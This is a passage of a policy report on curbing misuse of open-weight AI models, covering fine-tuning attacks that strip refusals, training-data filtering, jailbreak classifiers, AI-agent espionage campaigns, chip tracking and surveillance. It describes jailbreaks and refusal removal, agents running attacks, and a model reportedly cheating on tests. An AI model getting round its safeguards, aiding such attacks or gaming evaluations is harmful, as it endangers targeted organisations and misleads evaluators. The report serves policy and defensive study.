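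The defences did help against weak attacks. When the researchers limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2 per cent of the training data harmful, a carefully tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could protect a company whose fine-tuning data contains some harmful material. Against the full-strength attack, the model's score still ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of the two defences tuned this way.

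*TamperBench* measures whether a model will help with a harmful request, and a grader can be convinced by instructions that would fail in a laboratory. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the model can help someone build a weapon. But the result is very clear as a test of refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that two attacks that need no fine-tuning raised success rates against TAR and a similar defence from mostly below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

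### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. If this works, an attacker who removes the refusals gets a model that responds to dangerous requests but lacks the information needed to answer them.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. Most of the researchers worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, changing only what the text contained. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on versions with material related to biological threats removed.

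The team filtered hundreds of millions of documents in two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for technical terms that the researchers had collected from biology papers. It kept documents containing fewer than two of the terms, which made up more than 90 per cent of the total. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they were about dangerous biology, since a school textbook may also mention pathogens. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8 per cent of the main training documents.

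The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and are fairly harmless themselves. A model could get 46 per cent right by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. Their scores on subjects outside biology did not fall noticeably.

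The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers it had filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which quickly weakened one of those other defences.

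That is a big improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 if each chip rented for $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more at very little extra cost.

They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting the data. The harmless question set and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. This argument holds up well for a lone amateur but less well for a state laboratory or a rich group. If either of those published the retrained weights, everyone else could use them without paying for the data.

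### When the user supplies the missing facts

A much simpler weakness is that the filtered models can use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. Given the summary, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. An AI system that can search the web could find such papers itself.

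Another defence, circuit breaking, partly fixed this. It trains the model so that dangerous material disrupts its internal processing, which made the model bad at using the summaries. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on what the user lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a paper could also read it, so the model adds little. That holds for their test, because they chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary. But a novice with twenty difficult papers may need someone to explain them, combine them and notice which step is missing. The experiment did not measure whether a filtered model can do that, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters probably couldn't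 have. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from general biology.

Filtering also works better against some harms than others. Earlier experiments that removed toxic text from training data did not reliably make models better behaved. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can show without any special knowledge. If they are right, filtering will not work against fraud, because writing a scam letter takes only the ability to write persuasively.

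Hacking probably falls somewhere in between. Some exploits depend on obscure facts, but finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack. Moonshot, for example, removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on the company's own test by less than ten percentage points. A developer who wanted to remove the rest of the model's hacking ability might have to make it worse at programming, which customers would notice.

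The researchers also tried training the models on false biology, in the hope that an attacker would have to undo the errors first. This didn't work noticeably better than filtering, and in some runs the models ended up with more of the knowledge the training was meant to keep out. So for now the most durable safeguard, at least for biology, is to leave the material out of the training data. Nobody has publicly shown that this holds in a model the size of Kimi, and developers have to do it before pretraining, so they can't add it to a finished model.

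### What OpenAI's worst-case test can still tell us

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested the worst case for its misuse. Its researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as good as they could at two kinds of harmful work. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges by writing and running code.

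OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

OpenAI was right to assume that the refusals wouldn't last. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without them appeared afterwards. OpenAI's test was also much more demanding than asking the published model dangerous questions and counting the refusals, because few attackers could match the company's staff and computing power.

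The result is nearly worthless as evidence about today's models, though. It compared gpt-oss with the models of summer 2025, and open-weight models have since become far better at the long tasks that hacking requires. It doesn't settle the matter even for gpt-oss, because a test can find only the abilities that the testers manage to bring out. People keep building better software around old weights, and a later attacker with better tools or a better training method could get more out of the same file. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI made the decision without outside oversight.

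Other developers can reuse the procedure. Moonshot could run the same test on K4 before publishing it, and an outside evaluator could check the work. If the fine-tuned model came close to a dangerous threshold, the test would give little reason for confidence, since somebody would probably get the model past the threshold within a year.

### Why hosted models are easier to protect

The filters that providers put around hosted models are usually classifiers, which estimate how likely each request or answer is to be dangerous. Anthropic described a well-tested set in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company wrote rules about which kinds of content to allow, used a language model to generate many examples of allowed and disallowed content, and trained the classifiers on them. The output classifier reads an answer as the model writes it and can stop it before it is finished.

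In Anthropic's tests with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86 per cent succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 per cent against the protected one. The company also offered prizes for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly any harmful request. In a public trial in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, which took about five days. One of them used a universal jailbreak.

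The UK's AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, including models from several companies. But finding them was getting harder. For biological misuse, the experts took about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another that came out six months later. In February 2026 researchers at the institute automated the search, and their program found universal jailbreaks against the filters of Anthropic and OpenAI.

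An important weakness of the automated attack is that a provider can see the huge number of requests the filters block before one works. A filter that judges each request separately may eventually fail, but a person or program looking at the whole account would notice something odd long before that.

Nobody counts failed attempts on a downloaded copy of a model, so a user can keep trying until one gets past the safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If a provider hosts the model and closes the account after ten blocked requests, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Someone who can open ten accounts is back to 63 per cent, so bans work much better if the provider checks who its customers are.

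The provider can also learn from the attempts that succeed. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, for example, covered every user as soon as the model returned in July. In the autumn of 2025, the company caught a group using Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations after telling it that the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its detection and reported its findings to the authorities and other companies, as Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* recounts.

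None of these measures prevents all misuse. Anthropic noticed the espionage only after it had begun, and some of the break-ins succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues think classifiers can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks but are unlikely to stop them all.

The provider of a hosted model can block a jailbreak once it knows about it, but can't guarantee that there won't be another. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't reliably block even known jailbreaks, so the best it can do is release a model with fewer harmful capabilities to begin with.

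### What attackers have actually done

The most serious reported case involving an open-weight model began on 17 October 2026. A Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

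The group used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools, a way to divide the work among several copies of itself and a shared record of what they find. The group mostly used DeepSeek as the model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX sometimes exceeded 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

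The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at important points, and the techniques were mostly familiar, but the scale was different. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike thinks the agents let one operator try more techniques on more targets at once than would be feasible by hand. A single break-in used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At an illustrative price of 20 cents per million tokens, that would cost $280, a negligible amount for an intelligence service and affordable for many criminals.

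It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines or used a model hosted by DeepSeek or a cloud company. If it used a hosted model, the host could have seen thousands of hacking commands and closed the account, and the public release of the weights may have made no difference. If the group ran its own copy, no provider could have seen the commands or cut off its access.

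The FBI's warning about ARTEX on 13 November suggests that attackers often don't need to remove a model's safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI found that ARTEX users most often chose the DeepSeek Flash models because they are capable and cheap and have no "observable guardrails" when a user describes the work as security testing. Making a safeguard survive 10,000 steps of fine-tuning doesn't help if the model never refuses in the first place. Better refusals in DeepSeek's models would have stopped some of these users for a while, but those who can install ARTEX could presumably also download a version without refusals.

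ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Amazon found attackers using ARTEX to steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI models, then using those keys to run the search for more. When a provider bans an account whose key was stolen, it cuts off the victim, and the thief moves on to another key.

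In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Talos, the research team of the American security company Cisco, examined traces left by many attackers and found that safeguards had provided little protection. Most attackers persuaded the models to help without any sophisticated technique. Talos doesn't separate hosted models from downloaded ones here, so its findings can't be used to compare the two. But they suggest that laboratory results on universal jailbreaks make hosted models look safer than they are, because providers guard biology much more strictly than ordinary hacking, where honest customers may make exactly the same requests as attackers.

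It is still uncertain whether these tools turn amateurs into dangerous hackers. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. iTnews reports that one person in China probably carried out the attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which data on about 67,000 people was taken. But Talos found that an attacker's own skill still made a large difference and that novices had limited success.

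In July, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described another lone operator, who had mixed results. He used DeepSeek to find and attack targets without supervision, and hardly used Western models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, three of the attacks that the system tried on its own failed because of how the targets had set up their software. He carried out the successful attacks by hand, including one that extracted data. He did not fully compromise any of his intended targets.

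ARTEX has been as hard to withdraw as model weights. Its developer took the code offline on 8 October, nine days before Vapor Panda's campaign began, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

The victims had more control over what happened than DeepSeek or ARTEX's developer did. In one break-in, at a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents access keys from a 2022 file, and the organisation had probably never changed those keys. Changing them would have blocked that route for any attacker, whether or not they used a model.

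## What monitoring would have to see

If users can remove the safeguards, a government that wants to stop misuse has to notice it and step in. It could monitor several points, from the data centre where a developer trains a model to the laptop where somebody runs it, but monitoring closer to the misuse means watching more innocent people.

### Large training clusters

Training a frontier model is hard to hide. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that developers often train with, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Finishing such a run in three months therefore takes about 6,400 H100s, and the servers containing them draw about 8 megawatts. The electricity company will know about a site that size, the chip seller will have a record of the order, and satellite images may show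 the cooling equipment.

In the United States, the Commerce Department could do this kind of monitoring using sales records and inspections. In China, only the Chinese government can send inspectors, so foreign agencies have to rely on satellites, informers and whatever they can intercept.

All this shows that somebody has a large cluster, but not whether the cluster is training a language model or a weather model, or whether the developer has left out dangerous data or plans to publish the weights. Inspectors would have to see the developer's records or question its staff to find out. Still, watching clusters can give a government some months' warning that a powerful model is coming.

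Monitoring would miss smaller jobs completely. Retraining filtered models on biology papers took 17 hours on two chips, and removing refusals can take a few minutes. Lowering the limit doesn't help much. In May 2025 BIS directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. The new rule on remote access starts at about 750 H100s, which draw roughly one megawatt. Plenty of ordinary factories use that much, so nobody could find all such sites from the air.

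### Rented computing

A cloud company knows which account is renting which machines, for how long, and how heavily it is using them. If the company checks identity documents, it also knows who the customer claims to be. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it left office without finalising the rule. The November 2026 rule makes chip exporters ask who uses large foreign data centres. As National Law Review points out, it doesn't apply to data centres in the United States.

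A cloud company can learn more from how customers use its chips than from their names. Training a large model keeps hundreds or thousands of chips busy together for weeks, a pattern quite different from that of a chatbot answering customers, so the company could spot a customer who is doing it secretly. But it can't tell a fraudster's questions from a bank's without reading them. Some customers can prevent this by using confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that encrypts their work so that the owner of the machine can't read it. Hospitals have good reasons to want this protection, but criminals would also find it useful.

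Identity checks also fail when a front company rents the machines or a thief uses somebody else's account. They only work at companies that carry them out, and the US government can't make MWS Cloud in Moscow check its customers.

The biggest gap in monitoring is that running a model takes little hardware. Even Kimi K3, which takes up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, fits on 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model also needs working memory for the text it processes, so a user would probably rent three servers with eight chips each. At the same precision, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up only 15 gigabytes.

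| Model, at 4 bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Share of a 750-chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 1.4 terabytes | 18 chips of 80 gigabytes, or 24 with room to work | 2.4 to 3.2% |
| 30 billion parameters | 15 gigabytes | One gaming card with 24 gigabytes | About 0.1% |

A data centre just below the limit could run about 30 copies of Kimi at once for companies from China, Russia and the other places the rule covers. The rule sets no limit for customers from elsewhere, so a criminal in Ohio could rent 24 chips at $4 an hour each, for a total of less than $100 an hour. BIS wrote the rule to slow down Chinese training, so this isn't really a fault, but people who cite the rule as a way to control the use of open weights are mistaken.

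A government could require identity checks for 24 or more chips. That would cover many universities, hospitals and start-ups but miss the gaming card. The threshold would also become less useful every year if Toner is right that the amount of hardware needed for any given ability keeps shrinking.

### Model repositories

Hugging Face can see which account uploads a model and roughly how often people download it. It also lets publishers require users to log in, give their details and sometimes wait for approval before they can download files. The company would have to do this monitoring itself, though a government could order it to.

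The simplest way for a repository to check uploads is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and compare it with the hashes of banned files. This finds exact copies, but changing one number in the weights produces a completely different hash. Comparing the weights works better, because a fine-tuned model usually stays numerically close to the original. The repository could also send each new model some dangerous requests and count the refusals. Often it wouldn't need to, since many people who remove a model's refusals say so in its name.

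Deleting these versions would deter casual users. More determined users could download the original model and remove its safeguards with free software, or look for a copy with the safeguards already removed on a torrent site or on ModelScope, Alibaba's repository.

The repository can record downloads of a model, but not what happens to the files afterward. A company might download Kimi once and share it with 10,000 employees, while an automated testing system might download the same files hundreds of times a week. Download counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people use a model, and they don't show what people use it for.

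### Chips that report where they are

Chip monitoring began as a response to smuggling. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS cannot reliably tell where chips end up after the first export. Bloomberg recently found Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the machines to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

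One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a signal. The chip replies with a proof of its identity, signed with a secret key built into it, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

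Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server, because the signal travels both ways. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. To fake a fast reply, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key.

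Nvidia already offers owners of its data-centre chips a related free service, Fleet Intelligence, which uses a small open-source program that the owner installs on each server. Nvidia says the program only reads data and can't change the machine's settings. The service reports each chip's temperature, power use, faults and workload, and shows the owner where the chips are. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it can also verify cryptographically that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The service works on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without that verification.

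Until this autumn, the service was voluntary. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it would do little against smuggling because operators could decline it. By early November, Nvidia reportedly required it of companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia announced it would require the service for all non-US neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It also said it would keep sending people to check on chips after delivery.

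The company says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less impressive than it sounds. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed alone. At a rough $45,000 a chip, servers included, that would also be about 100,000 chips. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.)

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company hasn't given a start date or explained how auditors will verify a location. A smuggler won't install the program anyway, so it is useful against smuggling only if somebody keeps a list of every chip sold and follows up on those that stop reporting.

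### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some kind of check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that negotiators made minimal changes. The defence bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

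The most detailed public version is Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to or moves within a foreign country. The department could choose among several mechanisms and vary them by region and company.

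| Mechanism | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | The chips were in the building that day | An owner with enough warning can move or borrow chips |
| Statements from a US company, or another one the department trusts | The company says it can account for its chips | It depends on honest and careful records |
| Timed messages | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | It needs a network connection |

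The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points out that a data centre kept off the internet for security could choose audits. Rehman (2026), who isn't a lawyer, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits when they ought to be random. The objection is sensible, since an operator who can predict an audit can make sure the chips are there for it. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment.

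The chip industry fought the bill on technical grounds. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes exist on H100s, and Nvidia's own announcement in November makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

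In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees for enforcement, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. Ten people can check companies' reports and follow up on some suspicious ones, but they can't visit many data centres. The June text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but wouldn't require it to.

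Informers might reveal more than data from the chips. An employee who has watched colleagues relabel boxes can tell investigators who the real buyer is, which a timed message can't show. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May, would pay informers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

None of this would reveal much about the misuse of open weights. A chip's reported location in Frankfurt can be accurate even if its user is running a fraud operation with DeepSeek. The June text also excludes all chips inside the United States and all products that aren't designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it wouldn't cover the gaming card.

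### Chips that limit their own use

A chip could in principle do more than report. Foster's original plan, which Reuters described before he introduced a bill, would have stopped chips without a proper export licence from starting up. The June text doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. Fleet Intelligence can't switch chips off. If a tracked chip turned up in Shanghai, Nvidia could stop supplying the customer who bought it, but the chip would keep working.

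There are good reasons to leave kill switches out of AI chips. A foreign hospital wouldn't want Washington to be able to turn off its machines, and a hacker who learned to trigger the switch could shut down thousands of servers at once. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. If buyers come to believe that Nvidia's chips have such functions, Huawei will sell more of its own.

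Even a kill switch would only separate licensed owners from unlicensed ones. To stop misuse, a chip would have to detect forbidden tasks. Similarly, in 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up its gaming cards, Nvidia made some new cards run at about half speed when they detected mining. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model, and by 2022 miners had software that restored the others to full speed.

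Mining was an easy case because it repeats one known calculation. A chip running a language model does the same kind of multiplication on large tables of numbers whether the model is writing a phishing email or a birthday greeting. A manufacturer could instead build chips that run only approved models, as a games console runs only approved games. But every student who fine-tuned a model would then need the manufacturer's permission to run it, and the millions of cards already in people's homes would still run any model.

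### What it would take to watch private computers

To see what people do with downloaded models, a government would need to put monitoring software that owners can't remove on every computer powerful enough to run one, including those already sold. The software would have to read what users type and what the model answers, and identify dangerous conversations. Searching for the model's files wouldn't be enough, because owning Kimi is legal and most people who own it do nothing wrong. The software would also have to send its findings over the internet, so the law would have to treat a computer that stayed offline as suspicious.

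Malicious users are hard to pick out because they are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people run models on their own machines and 1,000 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would find 990 malicious users, but it would also flag about a million innocent ones. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flagged would be malicious.

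| False-alarm rate | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |

If each alarm took an hour to investigate, about 550 investigators could get through a million alarms in a year. A large country could afford that, but its officials would be reading the private conversations of a million people who had done nothing wrong.

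A second test could cut false alarms, but probably by less than the first did. The innocent people who set off the first test would mostly be virologists, security researchers and crime novelists, and many of them would set off the second for the same reasons. Ten malicious users would still escape detection in this example.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains why somebody might want surveillance on this scale. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom argues that people have avoided one so far mainly by luck.

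In his main example, Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by running a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't ban glass or keep such a simple method secret for long. Threatening punishment would deter most people, but Bostrom thinks every large population contains a few who would destroy a city whatever happened to them. If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 of them in the world.

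Bostrom considers other ways out, such as halting dangerous research or changing people's motives, but doubts that either could be complete enough. That leaves what he calls extremely effective preventive policing, which means stopping nearly every attempt before it succeeds. In an extreme version he describes, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

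He doesn't recommend building this now, but he argues that if a black ball turns up, a society without such powers will probably be destroyed. He thinks people who reject surveillance in all circumstances should admit they are taking that risk.

Open-weight models are probably not a black ball of this kind. In Bostrom's example the instructions are all anyone needs, but instructions for a pathogen aren't enough to make one. Governments can also watch the companies that sell synthetic DNA, which are far fewer than the world's laptops. His argument would be much stronger if a model could guide a beginner through the whole process with materials from a supermarket.

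### Abuse, evasion and exemptions

The most obvious objection to Bostrom is that the people who run such a system could use it against their opponents, and he largely agrees. He writes that even preparing the system for later use, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", creates a risk that somebody will switch it on. He proposes requiring several independent bodies to approve each search and showing officials only what they need. These are good rules, but a government that controlled all the bodies could ignore them, and its critics would find it very hard to organise because the microphones they had to wear would record them.

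*Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by fourteen computer scientists and security experts including the modern encryption pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, examines a milder form of surveillance. Apple had just announced that it would check photos on people's phones against fingerprints of known child abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud storage. The paper accepts that the crime is terrible but opposes scanning on users' devices. It argues that such scanning searches everyone, including people nobody suspects. It also argues that only a policy decision limits the list of targets to child abuse, so a government could demand that the company add political material, and users couldn't check what was on the list.

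Their technical objection matters even more for AI models. The scanner has to run on the suspect's device, so the suspect can take it apart and try changes until something gets past it. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, programmers had extracted its fingerprinting software from the operating system and made two different images with the same fingerprint. An attacker could use that trick to make an innocent person's photo match an illegal one. Apple postponed the plan and dropped it in December 2022.

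Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, who worked for British intelligence, argued in 2022, however, that companies could make such scanning safe in many situations. But they were writing about child safety, where investigators often have a list of known images to look for. No list could cover every conversation in which a model helps a criminal, so the software would have to classify conversations by their meaning, and it would make many more mistakes.

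Bostrom's freedom tag would at least be harder to evade than a scanner, since its camera would film the wearer opening an unmonitored laptop. A scanner would mostly catch people who didn't bother to get around it, including plenty of careless fraudsters, but a group like Vapor Panda could use computers without the scanner.

Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike describes as a Chinese espionage group, also shows a limit that better technology can't remove. A state that monitors its citizens' computers is unlikely to apply the same rules to its own spies. Drafts of a European law on scanning private messages for child abuse material exempted services that states use for security and military purposes. Other states might refuse to take part, and people there could misuse a model without being watched. Bostrom accepts that surveillance would then need global governance strong enough to bring those states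 in. No treaty has let a rival search an intelligence agency's computers, although arms-control treaties have allowed inspectors into missile bases.

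## How much time restrictions buy, and what it is worth

Since watching private computers would cost so much, a more realistic aim for a restriction is to delay a dangerous capability. The delay is the time between the capability's first appearance at the frontier and its first open-weight release, and it makes up most of the adaptation buffer.

### What stopping a developer gains

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous capability in month 0, and three developers will be ready to publish an equivalent in months 5, 7 and 12. The delay is five months, because only the earliest release counts.

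| Restriction | First open release | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 5 | None |
| Stop the first developer | Month 7 | 2 months |
| Stop only the second developer | Month 5 | None |
| Stop the first two | Month 12 | 7 months |
| Hold up the first developer by 6 months | Month 7 | 2 months |
| Slow all three by 3 months | Month 8 | 3 months |

If one government can stop only the first developer and another can stop only the second, the first government gains two months by acting alone and the second gains nothing, but together they gain seven months. Slowing every developer a little can also gain more time than stopping the leader, and this is the best argument for chip rules. A theft or leak also counts as a release, so if stolen weights appeared online in month 3, every row of the table would be irrelevant.

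For example, if somebody had stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 in August 2026, attackers could have turned to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September or Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The delay could have been only a few weeks. It could also have been more than two months, because neither model is necessarily as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, and Moonshot deliberately made Kimi weaker at it.

### How far open models trail

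Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on average. It compared them using an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the leading closed model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results, and counted a match if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This is a lenient test. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

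Epoch thinks even these figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers focus on the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on and they had no active defenders. Overall, it estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months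 behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

AISI warns against applying its estimate to anything except hacking. It also doesn't claim that open models will keep up with the big jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on a separate index, which Epoch AI first built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Anthropic's researchers make the lag sound shorter in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which presents GLM-5.3 as the arrival of models like Mythos Preview, then less than five months old. But a lag of six or seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from roughly February, before Mythos Preview appeared. So GLM-5.3 can do the same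 kind of work as Mythos Preview, but on Epoch's figures it isn't as good at it. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with the model's scores.

The newest estimate of the lag in general ability is much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score as an open model and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it in November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December.

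| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
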